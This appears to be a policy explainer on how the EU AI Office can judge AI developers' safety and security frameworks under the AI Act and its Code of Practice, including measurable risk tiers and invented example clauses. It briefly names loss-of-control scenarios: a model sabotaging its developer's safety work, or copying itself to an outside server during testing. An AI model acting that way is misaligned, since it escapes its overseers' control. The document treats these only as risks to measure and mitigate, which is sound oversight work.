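# How the EU AI Office can judge AI developers' safety and security frameworks

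## The AI Office, the Code of Practice and the frameworks companies file

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its legal basis is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. Most companies that build the most capable models have also signed the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Each of them writes a safety and security framework under one of the code's chapters and gives it to the AI Office. The framework explains how the company assesses the large-scale risks of its models and keeps those risks acceptable.

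### Models, providers and the supervisor

The Act, as quoted in the European Commission's questions and answers, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the company distributes the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a rough lower bound of more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) for training. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation on a chip.

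The Act places its duties on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. The duties are the same wherever the provider is based. A model is "placed on the market" when the provider first makes it available in the EU, and several of the deadlines below run to or from that day.

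Extra duties apply to a smaller group of models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a press release on the start of enforcement in August 2026, lists the main kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over an AI, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Because nobody can measure such risk directly, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold a hundred times CSET's lower figure.

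Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current.

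It is uncertain how many companies the 10^25 threshold will cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter, who had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. They warned that the threshold, set when a handful of models exceeded it, might take in hundreds within a few years, and they asked the Commission to raise it or add criteria based on capabilities. The number matters to the supervisor because a small team of specialists could manage to read fifteen frameworks but not a hundred.

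The amended Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. Article 88, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. In practice, the AI Office's staff read the documents, talk to the companies and prepare the case, but binding decisions are legally the Commission's.

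National authorities have a much smaller role in overseeing general-purpose models than in enforcing the rest of the Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid model in which member states and the Commission share enforcement. But under Article 88, national authorities can only ask the Commission to use its powers over providers of general-purpose models, and only when they need that help for their own tasks. The drafters of the safety chapter thought the Commission had too few staff for the job. In July 2025 they backed a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people implementing the Act overall.

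### The Code and who has signed it

The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The Code supplies that detail. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after a process that had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thirteen independent experts drafted the text, according to World Internet Conference (2025). The title page of the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists nine of them. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups behind the chapter, with two vice-chairs each.

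The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. From here on, "the Code" means this third chapter unless otherwise stated. The chapter contains ten commitments. The first is to adopt a framework and the seventh is to report on each model. The others cover how to identify and analyse risks, how to decide whether they are acceptable, which safeguards to put in place, who in the company is responsible, what to do after a serious incident and which records to keep.

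Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet its legal duties and show by other means that it does. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the Code is an adequate way for signatories to demonstrate compliance. However, the Code's own statement of objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

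Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed all three chapters. Its list of 9 September 2026 has 21. The best-known American companies on it are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and the best-known European ones are Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other 13 are ServiceNow, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

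Eight names disappeared from the list of signatories between April and September, and one, AI Studio Delta, was added. The drop is less serious than it looks, because the eight were small organisations such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, and every large developer on the April list was still there in September. The European Commission's guidance on signing notes that a signatory may withdraw at any time.

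The length of the list is also a poor guide to how many frameworks the AI Office receives. A company with no model above the systemic-risk line can sign the safety chapter and then specify which of its models the chapter's measures will cover. Some of the 21 probably have no model above the line.

xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed the safety and security chapter only. It therefore owes a framework like the others, and has to satisfy the Act on transparency and copyright in some other way.

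Meta has signed none of the three chapters. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's account of the Code's publication, reports that Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. According to TechInformed, the company found the Code too restrictive and said that it set Europe "down the wrong path". Meta was still absent from the Commission's list in September 2026, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that Meta joined a different EU code in July 2026, the code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which deals with labelling images and text.

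### One model's paperwork

The two main documents are the framework and the Model Report. The framework sets out in general terms how a signatory assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models, including the levels of risk at which it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The Model Report describes a single model, its tests and its safeguards, and justifies in detail the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable. A signatory may write one report for several models if it cannot explain one model without the others, and small companies may give less detail.

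Suppose a company that has never filed anything realises on 1 March 2027 that a training run will pass 10^25 FLOP. It wants to release the model in the EU on 20 April. The Act sets the first deadline in the table, and the Code sets the rest.

| Step | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of the model | Without delay, at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will | 15 March 2027 |
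| Confirm the framework | At most four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | 6 April |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of confirming it | 13 April |
| Assess the model's risks in full and write the Model Report | Before release | Before 20 April |
| Release the model in the EU | Only if the company has found the risks acceptable | 20 April |
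| Reassess the framework | Every 12 months from release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | By 20 April 2028 |

The four-week period for confirming a framework can start before the model is finished, because the company must notify as soon as it knows that the threshold will be met. This company would have until 12 April, but its planned release brings the deadline forward to 6 April. In the tightest lawful case, the AI Office therefore has about one week with a newcomer's framework before the model goes on sale. The position is easier with an established signatory, because the AI Office already has its framework and the new material is mostly the Model Report.

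The company decides whether its risks are acceptable, and none of these steps requires it to wait for the AI Office to approve the framework before releasing the model. The AI Office can object before or after release, but it has to take the initiative.

After a model's release, a signatory must keep both its framework and its Model Report current. It must reassess the framework before the 12 months are up if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework no longer suits the risks or that staff are not following it. The Code's examples include a material change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and safeguards that have become less effective. Any new version of the framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why, and the company must send it to the AI Office within five business days of its confirmation.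 For the Model Report, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists two developments that require the company to repeat the full risk assessment: the grounds on which it judged the risks acceptable no longer hold, or the way people use the model or build it into other systems has changed substantially.

Outsiders may see little of this. CSET points out that signatories need to publish only summaries of the two documents, only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or mitigate the risk. Some companies publish their frameworks anyway, but the Code guarantees the full text only to the AI Office, so the Office cannot rely on researchers and journalists to catch weak passages it misses.

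### When the duties and the powers began

Providers that place new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to comply with the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's formal powers over providers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these powers include demanding information, obtaining access to a model for testing, requiring safeguards, restricting or recalling a model, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, but did not change these dates.

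For the year in between, the AI Office had to rely on information it received from providers and on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. It says these dialogues remain its "first tool of choice" now that it has stronger powers. It has already used some of those powers, sending its first binding requests for information in August 2026 after a series of safety incidents.

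The third date is 2 August 2027, the deadline for providers to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This older group includes OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Code's drafters named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. A signatory that has released even one new model with systemic risk since August 2025 still needs a framework now, because a framework describes the company's processes for all its models.

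### Who decides what is good enough

The company writes the framework and sets the level of risk it will accept. CSET argues that because a signatory has to define measurable levels of risk in advance, it is harder to relax the standard when a release date is close and a test result is inconvenient. But a company can still choose a lenient standard in advance. The company also does its own yearly check on whether the framework suits the risks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders in which a group of organisations and researchers raised a related worry. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

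The AI Office can easily establish that a company filed no framework or filed it three weeks late. It is harder to judge a framework that arrives on time and has something under every required heading, but commits the company to very little. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure for acceptable risk that such a framework would fail to meet. The Code's standard is that a framework be "state-of-the-art" and its measures "appropriate", so the AI Office needs some way to measure frameworks against those terms if it is to dispute a company's claim that it has met them.

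## The legal duty behind a framework, and what signing the Code changes

The AI Act does not require any company to write a safety and security framework. The duties behind the framework are in Article 55, which concerns what a company does with its models, not how it describes its policy. If the AI Office thinks a framework is too vague, it has to connect the vagueness to a duty in the Act before the Commission can treat it as an infringement.

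### The four duties in Article 55

Under Article 55(1), the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- (a) evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether the risks come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
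- (c) keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- (d) ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Most disputes about a framework will come under point (b), the least specific of the four. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models might do, and leaves companies to decide much of what the term covers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly worry in *Regulating AI Agents* that the discretion codes and standards leave to providers could weaken the limits on AI agents. The Code narrows that discretion somewhat. CSET notes that signatories must assess four specified risks, including offensive hacking, whatever else they identify.

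The Act does require every provider to keep technical documentation of its model, including the testing process and the evaluation results, and to supply it on request (Article 53(1)(a), as amended in July 2026 and reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page). Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. This documentation covers a single model and the tests on it, and doesn't commit the company to a level of risk at which it would add safeguards or hold back a future model.

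That comes from the framework, which signatories promise to adopt under Commitment 1 of the Code. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, contains the text. Some of the other commitments follow Article 55 almost word for word. Commitment 6, for example, requires the same "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" as point (d), and Commitment 9 requires the same incident reporting as point (c). The framework has no counterpart in Article 55. It is the drafters' method for organising the work that points (a) to (d) require, so a company outside the Code can lawfully have no framework, provided it does that work and can show it.

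### Codes, standards and other means of compliance

Article 55(2) sets out how a provider can show that it complies, in nearly the same words as Article 53(4) uses for the general duties. A provider may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is available. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

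A presumption of conformity means that the authority must assume the company complies unless it can show otherwise. The Act gives this presumption only to companies that follow harmonised standards. Recital 117, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the AI Office must first have found the standard suitable to cover the duties in question.

Signing the Code therefore does not bring a presumption of conformity, though the claim that it does is common. CSET made that claim in July 2025 and called the presumption a strong incentive to sign. DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the same month, says there is no such presumption, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft attributes the same view to the Commission. The wording of the Act supports the law firms, as does the Code's own caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence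 of compliance. CSET was right that signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. But those benefits come from the Commission's approach to enforcement, which it could change without any change in the law.

Adherence is still evidence of compliance, and probably strong evidence. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is adequate, so it would struggle to argue that a company that did everything in the Code had nevertheless infringed Article 55. It might succeed if a danger appeared that the drafters had not foreseen. But only a company that follows the Code can use this defence. Signing isn't enough, because a signatory whose framework falls short of Commitment 1 is not adhering to the Code on that point.

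Only providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance, and it is also unclear whether the Code has been approved in that sense. Under recital 117 the Commission may approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that gives the code general validity across the EU, and DLA Piper expected such an act to follow. According to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a report by the digital-governance project CADE, the document the Commission published on 1 August 2025 was an opinion. The Commission's page listing the signatories mentions a confirmation by the Commission and the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives, but no implementing act. On a strict reading, even signatories might have to demonstrate alternative means until such an act exists. The Commission evidently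 doesn't read the Act that way, since it invites providers to rely on the Code.

### Three judgments about adequacy

The word "adequate" comes up in three separate judgments about the Code and the companies.

| Subject | Who decides | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code itself | The AI Office and the AI Board, under Article 56 | Does the Code cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55? | The Commission may set common rules instead |
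| One signatory's framework | The signatory, at least once a year, and the AI Office when it monitors adherence | Do the processes and measures suit the risks of this company's models? | The signatory must update the framework, or it loses the Code as evidence on that point |
| A non-signatory's alternative | The Commission | Do the company's own measures satisfy Article 55? | The company has not shown that it complies |

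The Code passed the Commission's assessment in August 2025. If it had failed, *Article 56* would have allowed the Commission to impose common rules on all providers by implementing act. According to CADE, the Commission found that the Code had clear objectives and practical tools, and that it lacked formal key performance indicators but its reporting commitments were adequate for now. A company can't cite this result in defence of its own framework, because the Commission assessed the Code, not the frameworks companies write under it. The lack of indicators also makes the AI Office's job harder, since it has no agreed measures for scoring a framework.

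The AI Office can reach its own view of a signatory's framework, whatever the result of the signatory's own yearly check. This follows from one of the Code's stated objectives, which is to enable the Office to assess whether companies that rely on the Code comply with the Act. However, neither the Act nor the Code provides for a formal decision that a framework is adequate or inadequate. If a company disagrees with the Office's view, the Commission has to use its powers under the Act.

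Meta refused to sign the Code, so it is the obvious candidate to be assessed on alternative means of compliance. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how their own measures ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. In practice, the Code is therefore a reference point even for companies that rejected it. CSET anticipated this, and called the Code a useful signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from other approaches.

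A gap between the company's measures and the Code's doesn't prove an infringement, though. Suppose a non-signatory sets no risk tiers but submits every model to a panel of outside experts who can block its release. Its gap analysis would show a large departure from the Code, yet the panel might assess and mitigate the risks well enough to satisfy Article 55(1)(b).

### What the Commission offers signatories

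In July 2025 the European Commission explained, in guidelines and in questions and answers about signing, how it would treat companies that sign the Code and those that don't. If a company adheres to the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on monitoring that adherence, according to its *General FAQ*. It also promises these companies increased trust because they are open about what they do to comply. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers.

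This approach makes the framework central to supervision, because the AI Office will check whether a signatory has kept its promises in the Code, and many of those promises are to write something specific in the framework. A signatory with a vague framework is therefore easier to criticise than if it had never signed.

The Commission also promised signatories some leniency at first. If they did not implement everything at once, it would "not necessarily" treat them as having broken their commitments, and would assume good faith and help them adhere to the Code. DLA Piper read this more broadly, as a promise that the AI Office would not reproach signatories for violating the Act in the year from August 2025. On either reading, the leniency is of little use to a company whose framework is still vague in October 2026, about fifteen months after the Code came out.

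Companies that don't sign the Code must report their measures to the AI Office. They may also get more requests for information and model access throughout each model's life, because the Office knows less about how they comply. The law firm Bristows interpreted this to mean that not signing "may be more trouble than it's worth". Signatories also have their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to keep application of the Code coherent.

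The AI Office cannot tighten the Code on its own. It must review the text at least every two years, but signatories choose whether to sign an updated version. Guidance is easier to issue, and in the recitals signatories accept that the safety chapter is to be interpreted in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could therefore publish its view of how precise a framework has to be without revising the Code. It would be sensible to do so before accusing a company of being too vague.

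### From a vague framework to an infringement

Suppose a signatory promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model gives hackers "significant help", but does not explain there how it would measure that help. To show that the company infringed Article 55, the AI Office would have to establish five things.

1. *The framework is vague on a point that the Code requires it to settle.* In this example that is fairly easy, because the Code requires measurable risk tiers. It would be harder if the complaint were about safeguards, for which the Code requires only a "high-level description". The recitals also allow the amount of detail to vary with the risk. In reply, the AI Office can cite the recital on interpretation, under which signatories accept that every commitment serves the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

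2. *The company therefore does not adhere to the Code on that point.* The company might answer that it achieves the same safety by a different method. The Code's recitals welcome alternatives that are more efficient and at least as safe, but only if the provider can demonstrate that they are. A company that can't explain how it measures "significant help" will have trouble doing so.

3. *Without adherence, the company cannot use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55.* This follows from the wording of the Act, but it is unclear how much the company loses. The Commission has addressed companies that opt out of a whole chapter, not companies that fall short on one measure. A signatory with one bad hacking tier could reasonably argue that its work on biological weapons and incident reporting still counts.

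4. *The company has no other way to show that it complies.* The argument may often fail here. Two companies could have the same sentence about "significant help" in their frameworks. One of them might also have an internal manual that specifies which hacking tests to run and which scores trigger which safeguards, while the other decides in a meeting the week before release. Their frameworks are equally vague, but the company with the manual may well be assessing its risks properly.

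5. *Failure to show compliance is itself an infringement.* This is the least settled point. The Commission could argue that a company that follows neither a code nor a standard "shall demonstrate" alternative means, and breaks the law if it can't. The company would reply that Article 55(2) only concerns proof, and that the Commission must establish a breach of one of the four duties in Article 55(1). The company's reading fits better with the rules on fines, which require the Commission to find an infringement.

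The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only two months, so there is no case law to settle such questions. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, who edits the commentary, says that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

The AI Office has a better argument that does not depend on the Code. If nobody at the company can say what would count as "significant help", the company can't conclude from its test results whether the risk is acceptable. It has therefore not assessed the risk as Article 55(1)(b) requires, even though it has run tests. To make this argument, the AI Office needs to know what is in the company's internal documents as well as its framework, because an internal manual with clear thresholds would refute the argument.

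### Code commitments and the size of a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for fining a provider of a general-purpose model:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure that the Commission requests under Article 93;
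- refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

In each case the company must have acted intentionally or negligently. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not on the list, so the Commission cannot fine a signatory merely because its framework falls short of the Code. It is also unclear whether the Commission could order a company to improve its framework and fine it for refusing, because the duties named in Article 93 do not include those in Article 55.

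The Code does matter when the Commission sets the fine for an infringement. The Commission must take into account the commitments that the company made in a code of practice, along with the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Article 101 doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. A company that tried hard to follow the Code and still infringed the Act has a good case for a reduction, and a much stronger one than a company that promised measurable tiers and then filed vague ones. The second company's signature might even help the Commission prove negligence, because it shows that the company knew what a framework should contain.

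## What a framework must contain and when its thresholds are too vague

Measure 1.1 of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* lists what a signatory must put in its framework, and an examiner at the AI Office can use the list to check for missing items. Measure 4.1 sets out how the signatory must define its systemic risk tiers, the levels of risk that it fixes in advance and uses to decide what is acceptable. The examiner can use this measure to judge whether the tiers are precise enough.

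### Eight items to look for

| Item | What the examiner looks for |
|---|---|
| Processes | A high-level description of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk, including what it plans but hasn't yet introduced |
| Trigger points | When the company runs quick tests between full assessments, and why it chose those moments |
| Acceptance criteria | The risk tiers, how the company uses them, and why |
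| Safeguards for each tier | A high-level description of what the company would need to have in place once a model reaches the tier |
| Timelines | When the company expects to exceed the highest tier its models have reached, with its assumptions and uncertainties |
| Outside input | Whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model and, if so, how |
| Responsibility | Who in the company oversees, manages, monitors and checks the handling of risk |
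| Updates | How the company revises the framework and how a new version gets its approval |

Readers need no technical knowledge to notice that a framework is missing an item, but spotting an incomplete item takes more care. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a useful comparison. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer and warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

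METR's imaginary developer runs quick tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each phase of later training, and before the model gets new tools or new teams get access to it. In a note below this list, METR reminds the developer to justify its choice of trigger points. A company that copied the list without adding a justification would have an incomplete framework. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes trigger points as computing thresholds that bring extra legal duties, which confuses them with thresholds such as the Act's 10^25 FLOP line. A company chooses its own trigger points, and they need not involve computing power.

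The company may give its timelines as ranges of dates or probability distributions, and it may draw on forecasts it made with other companies. The Signatory Taskforce discussed such joint forecasts in March 2026. METR's template has room for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, followed by the reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. If a company gives only a loose range, such as "in the coming years", and no assumptions, an examiner can't tell whether it has thought about the timing. A missing forecast can also be a sign that the company's threshold is unclear, since nobody can estimate when a model will reach a threshold without knowing what it is.

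The Code requires a company to describe whether outsiders influence its decisions. A company that allows no such influence must still say so, but one sentence is enough. Tests by independent evaluators don't count here, because the Code deals with them elsewhere.

The Code divides responsibility for risk into four jobs: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. A framework that only assigns risk management to a safety team is therefore incomplete. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have divided the jobs properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk is not also in charge of research or products.

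An examiner can also demand more than a framework must contain. METR lists benchmarks for each risk but notes that a framework need not include them. In a later version, METR (2025) marks whether each passage derives from the Code, from California's SB 53 (a law on the most advanced AI models), or from neither. It marks its example methods for assessing and mitigating risk as coming from neither, so a framework without them may still be complete.

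### The four risks that always need tiers

The four risks that every signatory must assess are:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- *Loss of control*: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
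- *Harmful manipulation*: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A company must use tiers for these four risks, but it may use other criteria for any further risk it identifies if tiers don't suit that risk.

The rule is demanding because some of the four risks are hard to measure. METR left its tier for harmful manipulation blank, noting that a measurable one should go there. Under loss of control, it included a tier for models that could sabotage the company's own safety work, and listed five unacceptable outcomes but no test of whether a model could cause them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found the severity of loss of control difficult to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. It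 also said that damage to the information environment seems inherently qualitative. An examiner should therefore expect rougher measures for manipulation and loss of control than for hacking, but the Code gives no grounds for accepting a blank tier.

A tier can also be too narrow. METR's weapons tier covers only chemical and biological weapons. METR explains that radiological weapons would cause relatively few deaths and that AI models can't remove the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. Those may be good reasons to spend less effort on radiological and nuclear weapons, but the Code lists all four kinds, so a signatory that copied the passage would have to explain why it has no tier for those two.

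### What "measurable" means

Measure 4.1 provides six tests for a company's tiers.

1. *Capability.* The company defines each tier by what a model can do. It may add other elements, such as how the model tends to behave.
2. *Measurability.* It is possible to measure whether a model has reached the tier.
3. *Headroom.* There is at least one tier that the model has not reached.
4. *Decision rule.* The company describes how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
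5. *Justification.* The company explains why deciding in this way keeps the risks acceptable.
6. *Safety margin.* The company leaves room for error when it applies the tiers.

Most arguments about vagueness will be about the word "measurable", which the Code's glossary does not define. Being able to give a model a label such as "moderate" or "critical" should not be enough to make a tier measurable, because every tier would then qualify and the word would add nothing. Measure 3.4 allows those labels, but for a different step, in which the company estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be.

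Nothing in the Code requires a tier to include a number, although the strictest standard would. Caputo and colleagues favour tiers of the form "X% chance of Y harm" wherever the evidence allows, as in nuclear safety and aviation. They think this suits cybersecurity, which has well-tried methods and existing systems for reporting attacks, and where AI will probably cause minor damage before it causes major damage. The Code's tiers instead start from capabilities, which Caputo and colleagues would use only where neither figures nor scenarios work.

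The text best fits a reading between these two, in which a tier is measurable if two competent teams, testing the same model separately, would agree on whether the model had reached it. The Code's testing rules support this reading because they require evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that the same data, methods and conditions give consistent results. Consistent results are of little use if people can still disagree about which tier the model has reached. This reading also allows thresholds without percentages, such as "The model copied itself to an outside server during a test, without help", because two teams could agree on whether that happened.

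METR's cyber tier turns a general description into a measurement. The description is of a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself at no more than the cost of human experts, and two teams could disagree about whether a model fits it. METR then specifies that a model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For biological weapons, METR uses a comparison instead. A model presumably reaches that tier if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already added safeguards as a precaution. A company whose models had passed these thresholds would also need higher tiers that its models had not yet reached.

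A tier can be measurable and still be a poor indicator of risk. METR cautions that benchmark scores don't map clearly onto real-world harm, and Caputo and colleagues note that tests show only the least a model can do. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies typically compare test results with a capability threshold but don't estimate the actual risk. The Code requires both, and CSET explains that a company has to compare its risk estimates with criteria it set in advance. So an examiner who is satisfied that a tier is measurable still needs to read the justification for it.

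The AI Office could define "measurable" in guidance. The Code's drafters urged it to keep providing guidance as the technology develops, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

### The safety margin

A safety margin means that the company treats a model as having reached a tier somewhat before its test scores get there. The Code lets the company choose the size of the margin, but the margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the tests, that the tests missed some of what it can do, or that the safeguards fail. Caputo and colleagues suggest matching the margin to the measurement error, so that a company with more accurate tests can use a smaller one. They would also require larger margins at the more dangerous tiers.

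The Code is unclear about whether the framework itself has to state the safety margin. Measure 4.1 requires the company to describe in its framework how it will decide whether risks are acceptable, and the margin is part of that decision. But the Code asks for "details of the safety margins" only in the Model Report. A company could reasonably leave the exact margin for each model to the report, but it would have more trouble defending a framework with no method for choosing margins.

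### Two clauses on cyber offence

The two clauses below are invented. Company A's framework contains this passage:

> We will not release a model that gives significant help with sophisticated cyberattacks unless appropriate safeguards are in place. We assess this through a range of evaluations and expert judgement, and we err on the side of caution.

Company B's framework is longer:

> A model reaches Cyber Tier 3 if it takes over a simulated company network without human help in at least 20 of 40 attempts. We spread the attempts over four networks, each of which would take a skilled human attacker about 40 hours. We switch off the model's safeguards and give it the tools that a well-funded criminal group could build. Our best model has succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts. Better tools have raised our models' success rates by up to 15 percentage points after release, so we apply the Tier 3 safeguards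 once a model succeeds in 14 attempts. We release a model at this tier only to customers whose identity we have checked, and only after outside testers have spent 1,000 hours without finding a general way round our filters. We consider the risk acceptable below the tier because attackers still need skilled people for most of a large attack, and at the tier because the checks and filters keep criminals from using the model.

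| Test | Company A | Question to send to Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Barely passes, since helping with attacks is something a model can do | Which attacks count as sophisticated? | Passes |
| Measurability | Fails | What test result would count as "significant help"? | Passes |
| Headroom | Impossible to tell | Have any of your models already reached this level? | Passes, with 6 successes against 20 |
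| Decision rule | Fails, because any safeguard could be "appropriate" | Which safeguards would allow you to release such a model? | Passes for cyber offence, but does not cover overall risk |
| Justification | Missing | Why is it acceptable to release a model that gives slightly less than "significant" help? | Present, but needs evidence |
| Safety margin | Fails, because "caution" has no size and no method | How far below the level do you start adding safeguards? | Covers only better tools |

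Company B would get a letter too, though a shorter one. The examiner's first concern would be the margin. It allows for better tools after release, but not for luck in the tests, and 40 attempts is a small sample. Take a model that really succeeds 35 percent of the time. Better tools could later bring it up to 50 percent, which is the tier, so Company B means to catch it at 14 successes. Yet by chance alone such a model has about a 44 percent chance of scoring 13 or fewer, and the company would then release it without the Tier 3 safeguards. The examiner could ask: *What margin do you leave for chance in your own tests, and for the possibility that your filters fail?*

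The justification also needs support. Company B claims that below the tier attackers still depend on skilled people, but a model that takes over a network in 13 of 40 attempts could save a criminal group a great deal of skilled work. A fair question would be: *What evidence do you have that a model which succeeds one time in three leaves attackers dependent on experts?*

The examiner should first check whether the rest of the framework covers overall risk, since a clause on hacking is an odd place to address it. If nothing elsewhere does, the examiner should ask what the developer does with a model that is just below the framework's tiers for several risks at once. METR notes that the Code prescribes no particular method. One option METR lists is a general limit on harm, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

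Both companies also have the same gap, because their clauses deal only with release. Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again before going ahead. METR's imaginary developer has separate safeguards for different stages. Before it even develops a model at the cyber tier, for instance, it must have security that would prevent most malicious attackers from stealing the model. The examiner could ask both companies: *What happens if a model reaches the tier while you are still training it?*

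### A clear tier that no model will reach

Company C, also invented, has only one cyber tier. A model reaches it by shutting down the simulated electricity grids of three EU countries within a day, without human help, in at least 95 of 100 attempts. Two teams could easily agree on whether a model had done that. The tier is also far above anything the company's models can do, but a model could help thousands of criminals attack hospitals without reaching it.

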